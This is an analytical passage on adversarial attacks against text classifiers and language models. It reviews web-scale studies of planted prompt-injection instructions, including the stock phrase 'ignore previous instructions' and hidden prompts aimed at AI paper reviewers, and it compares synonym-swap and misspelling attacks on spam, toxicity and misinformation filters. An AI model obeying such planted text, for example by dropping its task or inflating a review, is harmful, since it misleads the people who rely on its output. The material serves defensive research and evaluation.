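Prompt injection attacks are easier for researchers to count because the text is often on a public web page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, collected in October 2025. The researchers looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million addresses.

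Two other sources, which scan computers connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. The researchers inferred the instructions' purposes and sometimes gave one instruction several labels.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
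| Expose automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Improve the reputation of a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain secret information | 13 | 10 |

Only the fifth group closely resembles the decision manipulation described earlier. It includes 502 attempts to force a positive review and 48 to promote a job candidate. Many website owners were instead trying to keep AI systems away from their material, so they should not be counted as fraudsters. The fake "military glasses" page with instructions for an advert reviewer is one of a small minority with an obvious commercial aim.

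Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions worked. They asked 13 language models to summarize 100 pages containing different instructions, presenting each page in four formats. Across all 5,200 tests, the models followed the planted instruction about 1.6% of the time. The rate was highest, at 8%, for small models that received only the page's plain text. Larger and commercial models followed 2.4 to 3.4% of instructions in that format.

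Giving a model a page's plain text was riskier than giving it the page's code, because many of the planted instructions were hidden from visitors. A model can sometimes detect from the code that a passage is hidden, but once a program extracts the text, the instruction looks like the rest of it. However, when pages were long, the code exceeded what some models could process, and they produced no usable summary. In six tests, a model recognised the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

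An 8% success rate could be useful to somebody with thousands of pages, but not to a job applicant with one chance. The trap for reviewers that ICML tested worked over 80% of the time, but it asked the model only to add two phrases to a review it was already writing. Most of the instructions on the web told the model to abandon its task. The 8% rate therefore applies to the crude instructions that people have put online, and a careful attacker could do better.

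Most of the instructions were near copies of each other, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of them, and 99% told the model directly to drop its current task. This fits the claim that attackers use simple methods, but the search made that result likely, because looking for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" will mostly find people who copied them. Such a search would miss an instruction in unfamiliar words, in most other languages, or on a page that shows it only to AI systems. It would also miss harmless padding with no instruction in it, which Sublime Security sees much more often in emails.

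Google scanned the same archive separately and found many false alarms from educational material. It left social media for a later study. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's conclusion that the injections came mostly from individuals running experiments or pranks, who had not adopted the advanced methods in recent research. Malicious cases increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. According to SecurityWeek, Google also started from known patterns, so its search could also miss attacks that didn't match them.

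### Attacks that nobody sees

All of this evidence over-represents attacks that somebody noticed. Suppose criminals make 1,000 simple attacks and 100 optimised ones, and defenders discover half of the simple attacks but only 5% of the optimised ones. The record would contain 500 simple attacks and 5 optimised ones, so optimised attacks would appear to make up 1% of the total when their true share is 9%.

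Companies also choose what to publish. A security company has a commercial reason to describe a striking attack its product caught, and less reason to describe one it missed. A company whose system was successfully attacked may prefer to say nothing. Microsoft's figures on the invisible characters used in 2026 were unusually detailed, but they counted only messages its filters had flagged.

A finished text rarely shows how its author arrived at it. A loan advert that says "funds" instead of "loan" could be the writer's first draft or wording chosen after 500 tests. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for forensic research on adversarial examples. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cited their earlier observation that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker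 using gradients in that field. This lack of evidence is a good reason not to assume that such attacks are common, but it doesn't show that they never happen.

### Have language models changed the methods?

Until recently, an attacker who wanted hundreds of fluent versions of a message had to write them or pay someone to do it. A language model can now produce them in minutes, even for someone who writes badly and knows nothing about machine learning. The attacker can then optimise the message without gradients or any other mathematics, by sending each version to a test account, telling the model which ones arrived and asking for more like them.

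Laboratory results suggest that this could work, since the rewriting attack on misinformation detectors described earlier needed only pass-or-fail answers. The million emails Barracuda reported, each with a hidden story, show that senders already want large amounts of varied text, but not that they tested the stories against a filter and kept the best.

Phishers have also automated the variation of web pages. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, a catalogue of phishing techniques, describes kits that change a page's layout, logo and colours so that it no longer matches known examples. One kit gives the page a random title each time. The comment on the poster described this kind of tool as the expensive part of cybercrime. The catalogue doesn't include figures on how widely phishers use such kits. Random variation is still simpler than a search guided by the detector's output.

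The clearest change in the 2025 and 2026 evidence is that attackers now address AI systems directly and hide text that only software will read, mostly with methods that take little skill. To find out whether attackers are also searching systematically for wording that gets past a filter, an operator would have to examine failed attempts together. Fifty slightly different loan offers from linked accounts, each closer to the filter's threshold than the last, would reveal such a search.

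## Does adversarial text research study the attacks that matter?

A spammer who tests fifty versions of a loan offer does by hand what many researchers' programs do automatically. But researchers usually give these programs information the spammer lacks, such as the classifier's scores, and impose limits the spammer can ignore.

### The usual experiment

Researchers typically start with texts that people have labelled and keep the ones that a classifier labels correctly. A program changes some words or characters in each text and sends the new version to the classifier. If the label stays the same, the program uses the classifier's score to choose its next change. It stops when the label flips or when it runs out of permitted changes. The researchers then report the attack success rate.

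Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give this search a general form. Starting from a correctly labelled text *x*, the program looks for an altered text *x*′ such that

*G*(*x*′) = 1 and *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x*′) = 1 for every *i*.

*G* is 1 if the attack has reached its goal, usually a different label. Each *C* is 1 if the altered text satisfies a particular constraint, such as keeping its meaning, staying grammatical, sharing most of its characters with the original, or looking unmodified to a reader. The appropriate constraints depend on the attacker's goal. Good grammar, for example, matters to someone trying to get a plagiarised paper past a plagiarism checker.

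TextFooler, a widely used attack program, ranks each word in a text by how much it affects the classifier's score, then replaces the most influential words with synonyms until the label changes. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) gives an example from a similar program. A classifier had labelled a sentence about the Trump administration and Russia as propaganda with 95% certainty. After trying 26 versions, the program replaced the first word, "Despite", with "Given", and the classifier labelled the sentence as harmless with 55% certainty.

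Programs like these can have very high success rates. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt to classify text, TextFooler changed 85 to 95% of the labels on five datasets. Three of the datasets contained film and business reviews, and the other two contained pairs of sentences to be classified by whether one follows from the other. Hardly anybody has a reason to make software label a good film review as bad. Yet all eleven earlier attack papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed used reviews or similar texts, and only three also tested a classifier for fake news or hate speech.

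### Texts the classifier already gets wrong

Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of an attacker who needed indistinguishable changes. They also ask why an attacker would search for small changes at all, since every classifier makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs. An attacker who can choose what to submit can try unaltered texts until one gets through. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, after the examples researchers set aside to measure a model's ordinary errors.

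Many defences against small changes make a classifier slightly worse on ordinary inputs, which helps an attacker who sends only unaltered text (the test set attack). Suppose a filter misses 1% of unaltered spam and 80% of spam that a program has altered with synonyms. A new defence lowers the miss rate on altered spam to 40% but raises the rate on unaltered spam to 2%. A researcher who measures only the altered texts would see a large improvement, but a spammer who alters nothing gets twice as many messages through.

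Ian Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on the paper about how much ordinary errors matter for security. He argues that the usual test examples may not resemble what a model will face after deployment. An attacker also cares whether an error is easy to find, whether it works repeatedly and whether other models share it. A filter that misses one odd message in a hundred may be safer than one that makes fewer mistakes but always fails when an attacker makes the same simple change.

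Goodfellow suggests choosing between models according to how often attackers will be present, the same comparison that Raff and colleagues made later. In the spam example, the defence adds 1 percentage point of ordinary errors and removes 40 points of errors under attack. If all errors are equally bad, the defence is worth using when more than 2.4% of the spam contains this kind of synonym. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how many attackers use the method that the defence stops, and nobody has a good estimate of that for synonym programs.

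### Ten security datasets and no scores

Chen and colleagues tried to make the experiment more realistic. They collected ten datasets for five tasks they considered relevant to security, and called the collection Advbench. They trained one classifier on each, using the basic version of BERT. The attack programs had access only to the classifier's decisions. For comparison, the researchers wrote a simple attack that needs no language model or dictionary. It misspells or splits words at random and adds harmless words that are common in texts with the desired label. They based its rules partly on disguised social media posts and on the experience of people who work in the field.

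The table gives the success rate of each attack, with the average number of queries in brackets. BERT-Attack uses BERT to suggest replacement words.

| Task and dataset | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Simple rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation: LUN | 0.4% (1,294) | 7.0% (3,967) | 7.2% (300) |
| Misinformation: SATNews | 2.9% (1,889) | 30.6% (5,102) | 4.4% (324) |
| Fake reviews: Amazon-LB | 9.0% (740) | 43.0% (1,625) | 38.7% (219) |
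| Fake reviews: CGFake | 18.2% (360) | 94.6% (401) | 97.2% (37) |
| Toxic text: HSOL | 10.4% (78) | 56.8% (139) | 72.4% (19) |
| Toxic text: Jigsaw2018 | 12.5% (202) | 40.4% (451) | 64.2% (79) |
| Spam: Enron | 0.1% (682) | 1.4% (2,955) | 6.5% (57) |
| Spam: SpamAssassin | 0.2% (962) | 2.2% (4,336) | 1.1% (60) |
| Sensitive information: EDENCE | 23.9% (95) | 90.3% (141) | 84.5% (21) |
| Sensitive information: FAS | 17.4% (131) | 92.4% (306) | 82.0% (53) |

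TextFooler did far worse here than in the tests on reviews and sentence pairs, probably in part because it could no longer measure how much each word affected the score. But Chen and colleagues also changed the tasks, so their results can't separate the effect of the missing scores from that of the different texts.

The simple rules beat BERT-Attack on five of the ten datasets and almost always needed far fewer queries, but they rarely worked on spam. Spam filters may be hard to fool in this test because the emails are long, averaging about 300 words, and contain many clues. The Enron dataset also combines legitimate mail from one company's employees with spam from other sources. A classifier can do well on it by learning what that company's mail looks like, which would not help a public email provider.

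These figures illustrate the test set attack. The SpamAssassin classifier was 99.3% accurate, so it misclassified 0.7% of the emails without any interference. If it made mistakes on spam as often as on legitimate mail, a spammer who sent different unaltered messages would get about one in 143 through. TextFooler succeeded with one text in 500. At an average of 962 queries per text, that is about 481,000 queries for each success, assuming the average includes failed attempts. The simple rules would need about 5,500. Someone with a single advert to deliver can't choose among 143 messages, but could still write new versions of it from scratch.

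The query counts for the simple rules leave out some preparation, because Chen and colleagues chose the harmless words, and how many to add, partly by checking what worked. For toxic text, they added 180 copies of one friendly word. Tweets in the HSOL dataset average 14 words, so the altered versions were more than ten times as long and would not fit in an ordinary tweet. A platform could easily look for such repetition.

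Some of the datasets also match the threat only loosely. Both misinformation datasets include satirical news, whose publishers aren't trying to get past a filter. The Amazon dataset separates reviews by whether they are verified, but an unverified review can be honest.

Even so, the choice of attack matters to the defender. The researchers tested a defence that identifies replaced words by their rarity and tries to restore the originals. On the HSOL tweets, it restored 85% of the texts altered by TextFooler but only 13% of those altered by the simple rules. A developer who tested the defence only against TextFooler would greatly overestimate its value against people who misspell insults. On the CGFake reviews, the defence restored fewer than 10% of the altered texts, whichever attack was used.

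Chen and colleagues tested only one kind of classifier, BERT, because they had limited computing resources. BERT was four years old when they published in 2022, and it is far smaller than the language models that companies now use to judge text. The results are good evidence that success rates depend heavily on the task and the attacker's access, but the exact percentages can't be applied to filters in use today.

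### What readers make of the altered texts

Chen and colleagues checked whether the altered texts were still valid by taking 100 for each program and task and having three people compare each one with its original. The raters gave 2 points if the altered text was still clearly abusive or misleading, 1 if it was ambiguous and 0 if the harmful meaning was gone.

| Attack | Fake reviews | Toxic text |
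|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| DeepWordBug, few characters changed | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| Simple rules | 1.78 | 1.98 |

BERT-Attack's toxic texts averaged 0.35, so at most 17.5% of them can have received full marks, compared with at least 98% for the simple rules. Most of BERT-Attack's apparent successes would be useless to a harasser, because the attack had removed the insult along with the words that the classifier recognised. A misspelled insult is still an insult, but a program that looks for synonyms can easily replace it with something harmless or meaningless.

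Morris and colleagues found the same weakness in reviews two years earlier. They asked people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that an altered review had kept its meaning, and considered an average of 4 ("agree") good enough. Reviews altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by GeneticAttack, another program that substitutes synonyms, averaged 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". The classifier was arguably right to change its label from positive to negative.

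Synonym programs make such mistakes because they judge meaning by numbers. They represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, and compare two vectors *u* and *v* by their cosine similarity:

(*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖).

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. TextFooler accepted a replacement word if the result was at least 0.5. Morris and colleagues compared different thresholds with people's ratings and found that 0.9 was necessary for words and 0.98 for whole sentences. They built these thresholds and an automatic grammar checker into a stricter version of TextFooler.

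| Dataset | Original success rate | Stricter success rate | Original meaning score | Stricter meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| One-sentence film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |

Most of the original successes therefore depended on loose rules about meaning. When the researchers removed only the new word threshold, the success rate on long film reviews rose back to 87.1%. They concluded that classifiers are fairly robust to synonyms that preserve meaning and grammar. This conclusion doesn't cover attackers who can misspell words or rewrite the whole text.

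Loose rules can also make a new attack look better than an older one. TextFooler's designers had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues applied the same rules to both attacks on the one-sentence reviews, GeneticAttack did slightly better, succeeding 95.0% of the time against TextFooler's 91.1% under the loose rules and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. But GeneticAttack needed thousands of queries per review, while TextFooler needed fewer than 100, so an attacker with limited attempts would prefer TextFooler despite its lower success rate.

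In the later reader study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people correctly labelled 87.5% of the reviews altered by the best of the nine programs, but only 55.4% of those altered by each of the two worst. The designers of those two programs had tested one on three people and the other on five. Of the 15 earlier attack papers that the researchers reviewed, three had no human evaluation, and only one reported more than 20 participants.

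Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that participants reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered reviews, while an automatic grammar checker found errors in only 17.7%. Morris and colleagues had used the same checker in their stricter attack, so readers would probably still notice errors in some of the texts that passed it.

These reviews were all 50 words or shorter. A few bad synonyms might do less damage to a long article, because readers can work out the meaning from the rest, but reviews this short can't show whether that is true.

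### Does an attack have to look natural?

Chen and colleagues give low priority to making altered text look natural, since a harasser only needs to get the insult past the filter. Tonni, Faustini and Dras replied in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025) that looking natural does matter for fake reviews and phishing emails. Customers will ignore a review that looks computer-generated, and security courses teach employees to treat errors in an email as a warning.

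One study measured how suspicious altered texts look to people, because earlier studies had asked only for a yes or no. It collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews, some untouched and some altered by one of four attack programs. Readers rated each review on a scale from 1, very confident that a human wrote it and no computer altered it, to 5, very confident that a computer altered it.

Untouched reviews averaged 2.05 and altered ones 2.42. Readers gave a 4 or 5 to 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the untouched ones. Dyrmishi and colleagues found a much larger difference, with participants suspecting 60% of altered reviews and 21% of untouched ones. Tonni and colleagues point out that the two results look more alike if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, which raises the figure for altered reviews to 71%. But this also raises the figure for untouched reviews to 61%, so the difference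 is still ten percentage points.

The two studies may disagree because they used different programs and different amounts of alteration. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included many heavily altered texts, with up to 40% of the words changed, and found that readers became more suspicious as the number of changes grew. Readers also often disagreed with each other: of the 315 reviews that three people rated, all three agreed on only 43.

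Readers' expectations also matter. In a smaller survey, Tonni and colleagues told people that most of the texts were computer-altered. The average rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered reviews and from 2.05 to 2.42 for untouched ones. The warning made people more suspicious of both kinds of review but no better at telling them apart.

These ratings don't show how disguising text affects a fraud, because nobody reading a film review in an experiment stands to lose money. The experiment in which typing errors gave phishing pages away is better evidence for the reply to Chen and colleagues. Researchers who study phishing therefore have good reason to require natural text, but the same requirement in a study of harassment would exclude the misspelled insults that people post.

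### Fifty attempts instead of thousands

Other researchers have focused on misinformation, where the attacker might be a propagandist or someone spreading a rumour. Przybyła and colleagues created BODEGA, a standard set of tests for attacks on four kinds of classifier. These detect false claims, propaganda in single sentences, rumours in Twitter threads, and news articles from extremely partisan sources.

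BODEGA gives the attacker the classifier's score, its general design and its training data, but not its internal parameters. The researchers considered full access unrealistic for a social network's filter. They thought it too strict to assume that an attacker knows nothing, because developers tend to use the same few popular models. They set no limit on queries because services differ in how many attempts they allow, but they recorded how many each attack used.

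Each altered text receives a score of

confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity.

Confusion is 1 if the label flips and 0 if it doesn't. The other two factors, semantic similarity and character similarity, run from 0 to 1 and measure how much of the original meaning and spelling remains. A successful attack with a semantic similarity of 0.80 and a character similarity of 0.95 scores 0.76. Scoring attacks this way requires no cut-off for how much an attacker may change, but it assumes that every attacker wants to keep the original wording.

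BODEGA also lets the attacker edit the classifier's entire input. For a false claim, this includes the Wikipedia passages used as evidence, and for a rumour, the replies from other users. A real attacker might influence some of this text, for example by posting replies from a second account, but could rarely rewrite all of it.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024), the follow-up to BODEGA, added a limit of 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social networks let a user post between 10 and 100 times a day. Its attack, TREPAT, uses a small language model to rephrase parts of the text. The simple version submits the rephrasings unchanged. The full version breaks them down into small changes, tries these in combination, and keeps the five best candidates at each step. The table shows how often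 the attacks flipped the label of a BERT classifier within 50 queries.

| Task | Average length in words | BERT-Attack | Simple TREPAT | Full TREPAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 34.6% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| False claims | 41 | 30.9% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumours | 320 | 5.3% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| Partisan news | 709 | 0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

BERT-Attack never succeeded on news articles because it first tests the effect of removing each word, which uses up all 50 allowed queries before it changes anything. Without a limit, this step would matter little, so an unlimited test can favour attacks that no ordinary user could carry out. When Przybyła and colleagues raised the limit to 250, an attack designed for unlimited queries overtook TREPAT.

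The scoring formula can also change which attack looks best. On propaganda, simple TREPAT flipped the most labels but had the lowest BODEGA score of the three attacks, 0.16 against 0.23 for both others. Without the factor for character similarity, simple TREPAT would score highest at 0.30, ahead of full TREPAT at 0.28 and BERT-Attack at 0.25. A propagandist wants to keep the message and has little reason to keep the original characters.

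To check the automatic scores, two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts, each with one text from TREPAT and one from a competing attack. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version better at preserving meaning in 64 to 75% of cases and more natural in 40 to 59%, depending on the task. These comparisons show which version was better, but not whether either was good enough to use. The linguists agreed with each other 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness.

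TREPAT still has an advantage over real users because it receives a score after every attempt. Przybyła and colleagues kept the scores so that operators could use the program to test their own filters but attackers couldn't use it directly. Real users may not even get 50 attempts if a platform closes accounts after a few blocked posts.

The success rates also seem to include changes that a propagandist wouldn't want. The propaganda figures match counts out of all 416 test sentences, and only about 29% of the sentences in that dataset contain propaganda. Many of the successes may therefore have made a harmless sentence look like propaganda. BODEGA can be set to attack only harmful texts that the classifier has caught, which would be closer to the propagandist's goal.

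Language models used to write attacks also often replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms, which changed the text too much to be useful. This would be a problem for someone trying to preserve an insult, but much less so for a fraudster whose message is supposed to sound polite.

### Old emails and newer classifiers

Spam filtering is the oldest subject in this field, but its standard datasets are dated. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025) trained six deep-learning filters on emails from SpamAssassin, Enron and a 2007 research collection. They tested changes to characters, words and sentences, and also paragraphs written by AI. Most earlier work on spam covered a narrower range of filters and attacks, and concentrated on adding innocent words.

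The attacker in these experiments can query a filter to learn how strongly it associates a message with spam. One method submits every word separately to build a dictionary of spam weights, which the attacker can reuse for any number of messages. A dictionary of 10,000 words takes 10,000 queries. A spammer who can see only whether an email arrived would also learn much less from each email.

Two other features of the study's design make its results hard to apply to a working spam filter. Hotoğlu and colleagues removed all links and numbers before training, so their filters could not examine the web address or telephone number that many spammers depend on. Some of the attacks also delete words or replace them with their opposites, which may fool the filter but can also remove the offer the spammer wanted to send.

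DeepWordBug's results on the Enron emails show how much a result can depend on the setup. According to Hotoğlu and colleagues, its designers reported in 2018 that it cut a filter's accuracy from 99% to 40%. When Chen and colleagues tested it, it flipped 0.0% of the labels. In the earlier test, DeepWordBug had access to the classifier's scores, and the classifiers were older kinds of neural network. In the later one, it had access only to the classifier's decisions, and the classifier was BERT. Either difference could explain much of the gap, so neither figure can be generalized to spam filters as a whole.

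A newer or larger classifier isn't necessarily harder to fool. In the BODEGA tests, some attacks were up to 27% more successful against GEMMA, a Google language model from 2024, than against the much smaller BERT. But the researchers had trained GEMMA for each task. A much larger model that an employer or platform prompts to judge text, without training it for the task, could fail in different ways.

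The 2026 experiments with résumés and conference papers tested language models in that role, but they added sentences or hidden instructions instead of altering existing words. The test on RedNote comments is closer to the older research because users had replaced words, but it didn't measure how many attempts they had needed.

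## What justifies studying and publishing attacks on text classifiers?

A program that makes a classifier mislabel film reviews is of little use to a spammer, but it can still be worth writing. Chen and colleagues, who criticised earlier papers for studying unrealistic attacks, name four purposes for altered texts: security, evaluation, explanation and training data. They complain that most papers confuse these purposes, often by claiming to reveal a security problem when the experiment suits another.

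### Four purposes and the evidence each needs

| Purpose | What the researcher wants | Evidence needed | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | To learn whether an attacker can get what they want | Success within the attacker's budget, with the payload intact | Only what the attacker would have |
| Evaluation | To learn how the model copes with the varied wording of ordinary users | Error rates on changes that people really make | Full |
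| Explanation | To learn which parts of a text drive the decision | The same change has the same effect in many texts | Full |
| Training data | To improve the model by training it on altered texts | Fewer errors on texts and attacks left out of the training | Full |

Chen and colleagues recommend full access to the classifier for every purpose except security, because researchers who want to improve their own model have no reason to work without its parameters. They see limited value in the common compromise of giving an attack program the classifier's scores but not its parameters, because real attackers rarely see scores and developers can see much more than scores.

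A text can reveal a weakness in a classifier even if no attacker would write it. Suppose a hospital's classifier marks "The nurse ignored my chest pain" as urgent but "The midwife ignored my chest pain" as routine. Nobody would write "midwife" to fool the hospital, but the classifier has learned to rely on a word that shouldn't matter, and a patient could be harmed as a result. One pair of sentences is weak evidence, because the first might have barely crossed the threshold. If the same swap changes the label in hundreds of complaints, the pattern explains part of how the model decides.

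When researchers use attacks to evaluate a classifier, a high success rate can overstate how often the classifier would fail in ordinary use. If a program tries 50 rewordings of a patient's complaint and the classifier gets one wrong, the attack counts as a success, but a patient who picked one of the 50 at random would have only a 2% chance of encountering the error.

Training examples needn't even be possible texts. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes a detector for prompt injection. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on altered versions of the numbers that represent a text inside the model, and these altered numbers might not match any real text. In another, they trained it on attacks that a language model had paraphrased. Both methods helped, and the paraphrases made the detector more resistant to much stronger attacks that were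 absent from its training data. Training this detector worked with much cruder material than the high-quality, slightly changed texts that Chen and colleagues had assumed would be needed.

### Studying an attack before it is common

Studying attacks early can help security because defences take time to build, and one started after a new attack appears will come too late for the first victims. Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that spammers could copy whole paragraphs of harmless text, about two decades before security companies reported phishing emails that did this with hidden text. A provider that had acted on the suggestion would have had plenty of time to prepare. Early preparation matters most for attacks such as invoice fraud, where a single success can be ruinous.

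Some researchers assume an attacker who knows everything about the classifier. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) justifies this with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. It adds that the design of many detectors is public anyway, and that attackers could infer or steal the rest. The assumption is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but a text classifier has no equivalent of the secret key in cryptography, which the defender can easily replace.

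Critics object that research on hypothetical attacks can take effort away from work on real ones. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who popularised very small changes to images meant them as a toy problem that was easy to measure, and hoped that solutions would carry over to other kinds of attack, but mostly they didn't. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence of the time, which protected a classifier of handwritten digits against small changes. When they altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defence failed every time. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the classifier, usually within about six attempts, and required no knowledge of the model. Goodfellow, a co-author, still defends research on small changes as basic science that may help security later.

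Others worry that researchers prefer attacking to defending. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The balance depends heavily on which reviews are included. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while one on defences with mathematical guarantees cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. With duplicates included, the ratio is 1.4 attack papers to one defence paper. It falls to 1.1 without the black-box review and rises to 1.9 without the defence review. The reviews also cover all kinds of AI, so the count is weak evidence about text.

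Zhang's better argument is that an attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold against every attack they can think of. Zhang accepts that researchers have to understand a threat before they can defend against it and doesn't want fewer attack papers. But that need justifies less and less new work on attacks that researchers have studied for years, such as small changes to inputs.

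### When a defence is worth its errors

The other objection is that preparing for a rare attack can make a classifier worse for everyone else. Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on ordinary text by *a* percentage points and raises accuracy on attacks by *b* points. If attacks make up a share *p* of all inputs, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

*bp* > *a*(1 − *p*), which means *p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*).

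With *a* = 2 and *b* = 20, the break-even share is 2/22, or about 9.1%. The table shows the effect on 10,000 messages.

| Attacks | Extra errors on ordinary text | Errors avoided on attacks | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 198 | 20 | 178 more errors |
| 500 (5%) | 190 | 100 | 90 more errors |
| 1,000 (10%) | 180 | 200 | 20 fewer errors |
| 2,000 (20%) | 160 | 400 | 240 fewer errors |

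Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a real calculation of this kind for an image classifier, where one defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. A second defence was more accurate than the first on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended model, but it was not the best choice at any attack rate.

These figures treat all errors as equally bad. If each extra error on ordinary text costs *C* and each successful attack costs *M*, the defence is worth using when

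*p* > *aC* / (*aC* + *bM*).

Gilmer and colleagues point out that losing an important email is worse than receiving a spam message. If it is ten times worse and all the extra errors are lost emails, the break-even share rises from 9.1% to 50%. If half of the extra errors are instead ordinary spam that gets through, the average harm per error falls and the break-even share is about 35%. For a company that faces invoice fraud, a successful attack might be ten times worse than a delayed email, which would lower the break-even share to 1%.

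When an operator weighs a defence against the errors it causes, the relevant attack rate is the one that would occur without the defence, which is hard to know once the defence is running. Suppose 12% of messages use a certain disguise, and the spammers give it up after the operator adds a defence against it. The measured rate falls to almost zero, and the defence seems to be causing errors for no benefit, but the spammers may return to the disguise if the operator removes the defence. If they switch to a different disguise that the defence doesn't stop, however, the defence has become useless.

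Some defences barely affect ordinary users. Legitimate email hardly ever contains the invisible characters that loan spammers used in 2026, so a filter can remove them with *a* close to zero, which is worth doing even if the attack is very rare. The calculation is therefore a much stronger objection to retraining a whole model than to a simple clean-up step. An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed among users. A loss of two points may be tolerable if it affects everybody slightly, but not if most of the wrongly blocked posts come from sex educators.

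### Should researchers publish working attacks?

A published attack lets defenders test their systems, but it may also teach somebody to attack them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) offer a way to compare the two effects in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language model in 2019 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed arguments from software security, where researchers usually publish flaws after giving the maker time to fix them.

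This works for software because a programmer can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to every user over the internet. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore ask whether a good defence exists, how easily it can spread, whether attackers would have found the method anyway, and whether they have the skill to use it. Publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to invent it.

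Attacks on text classifiers fall between software flaws and flaws in physical locks in how easily defenders can fix them. A large email provider can start removing invisible characters for all its customers at once, although small providers with poor filters may never do so. But no fix stops people from rewording a message, because a filter has to accept ordinary words. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases. They mainly had in mind misuse that is hard to fix because it exploits human habits, such as imitating an executive's voice on the telephone, so their conclusion applies less to a filter that one company controls.

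The form of publication matters too, because a general description helps a developer see a weakness, while a finished program also helps people who couldn't have built it. Przybyła and colleagues chose something in between with TREPAT, which requires scores that operators have and outside attackers usually don't. Secrecy can also help people who set traps. The NeurIPS organisers told The Transmitter that discussing their hidden prompts for reviewers in detail would make the prompts less effective.

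Defensive researchers use published attacks. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) tests a phishing classifier with three attacks from the TextAttack library and one of its own. The harmful-content study that cites Kerckhoffs's principle also uses published attacks, including DeepWordBug and TREPAT. Reusing attacks saves work and makes results easier to compare. It can also give false confidence, since Le and colleagues found that people hardly ever write the misspellings DeepWordBug produces.

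There is less evidence that publication leads companies to repair their systems. *All You Need is "Leet"* (2025) reports that Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, later gave high toxicity scores to altered texts that had fooled it in an earlier paper. Google may have fixed the problem because of the earlier paper, or it may have improved Perspective for other reasons. Fixing particular examples can also leave the general weakness in place.

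### Have attackers adopted published methods?

The clearest signs of copying involve short tricks that anyone can use. Smithsonian Magazine suggests that the practice of hiding instructions in research papers may have started with a social media post in which Jonathan Lorraine, a research scientist at Nvidia, complained about harsh reviews from language models. That would fit the near-identical wording of many of the instructions Lin later found.

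Authors seem to have copied at least one instruction without checking that it worked. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction from real papers that told the model to give only a positive review and mention no negatives. The model mentioned negatives anyway, and although it rated the paper very highly, it was just as favourable without the instruction. A trick can therefore spread because it is easy and sounds plausible, so the number of people who use it is a poor measure of how dangerous it is.

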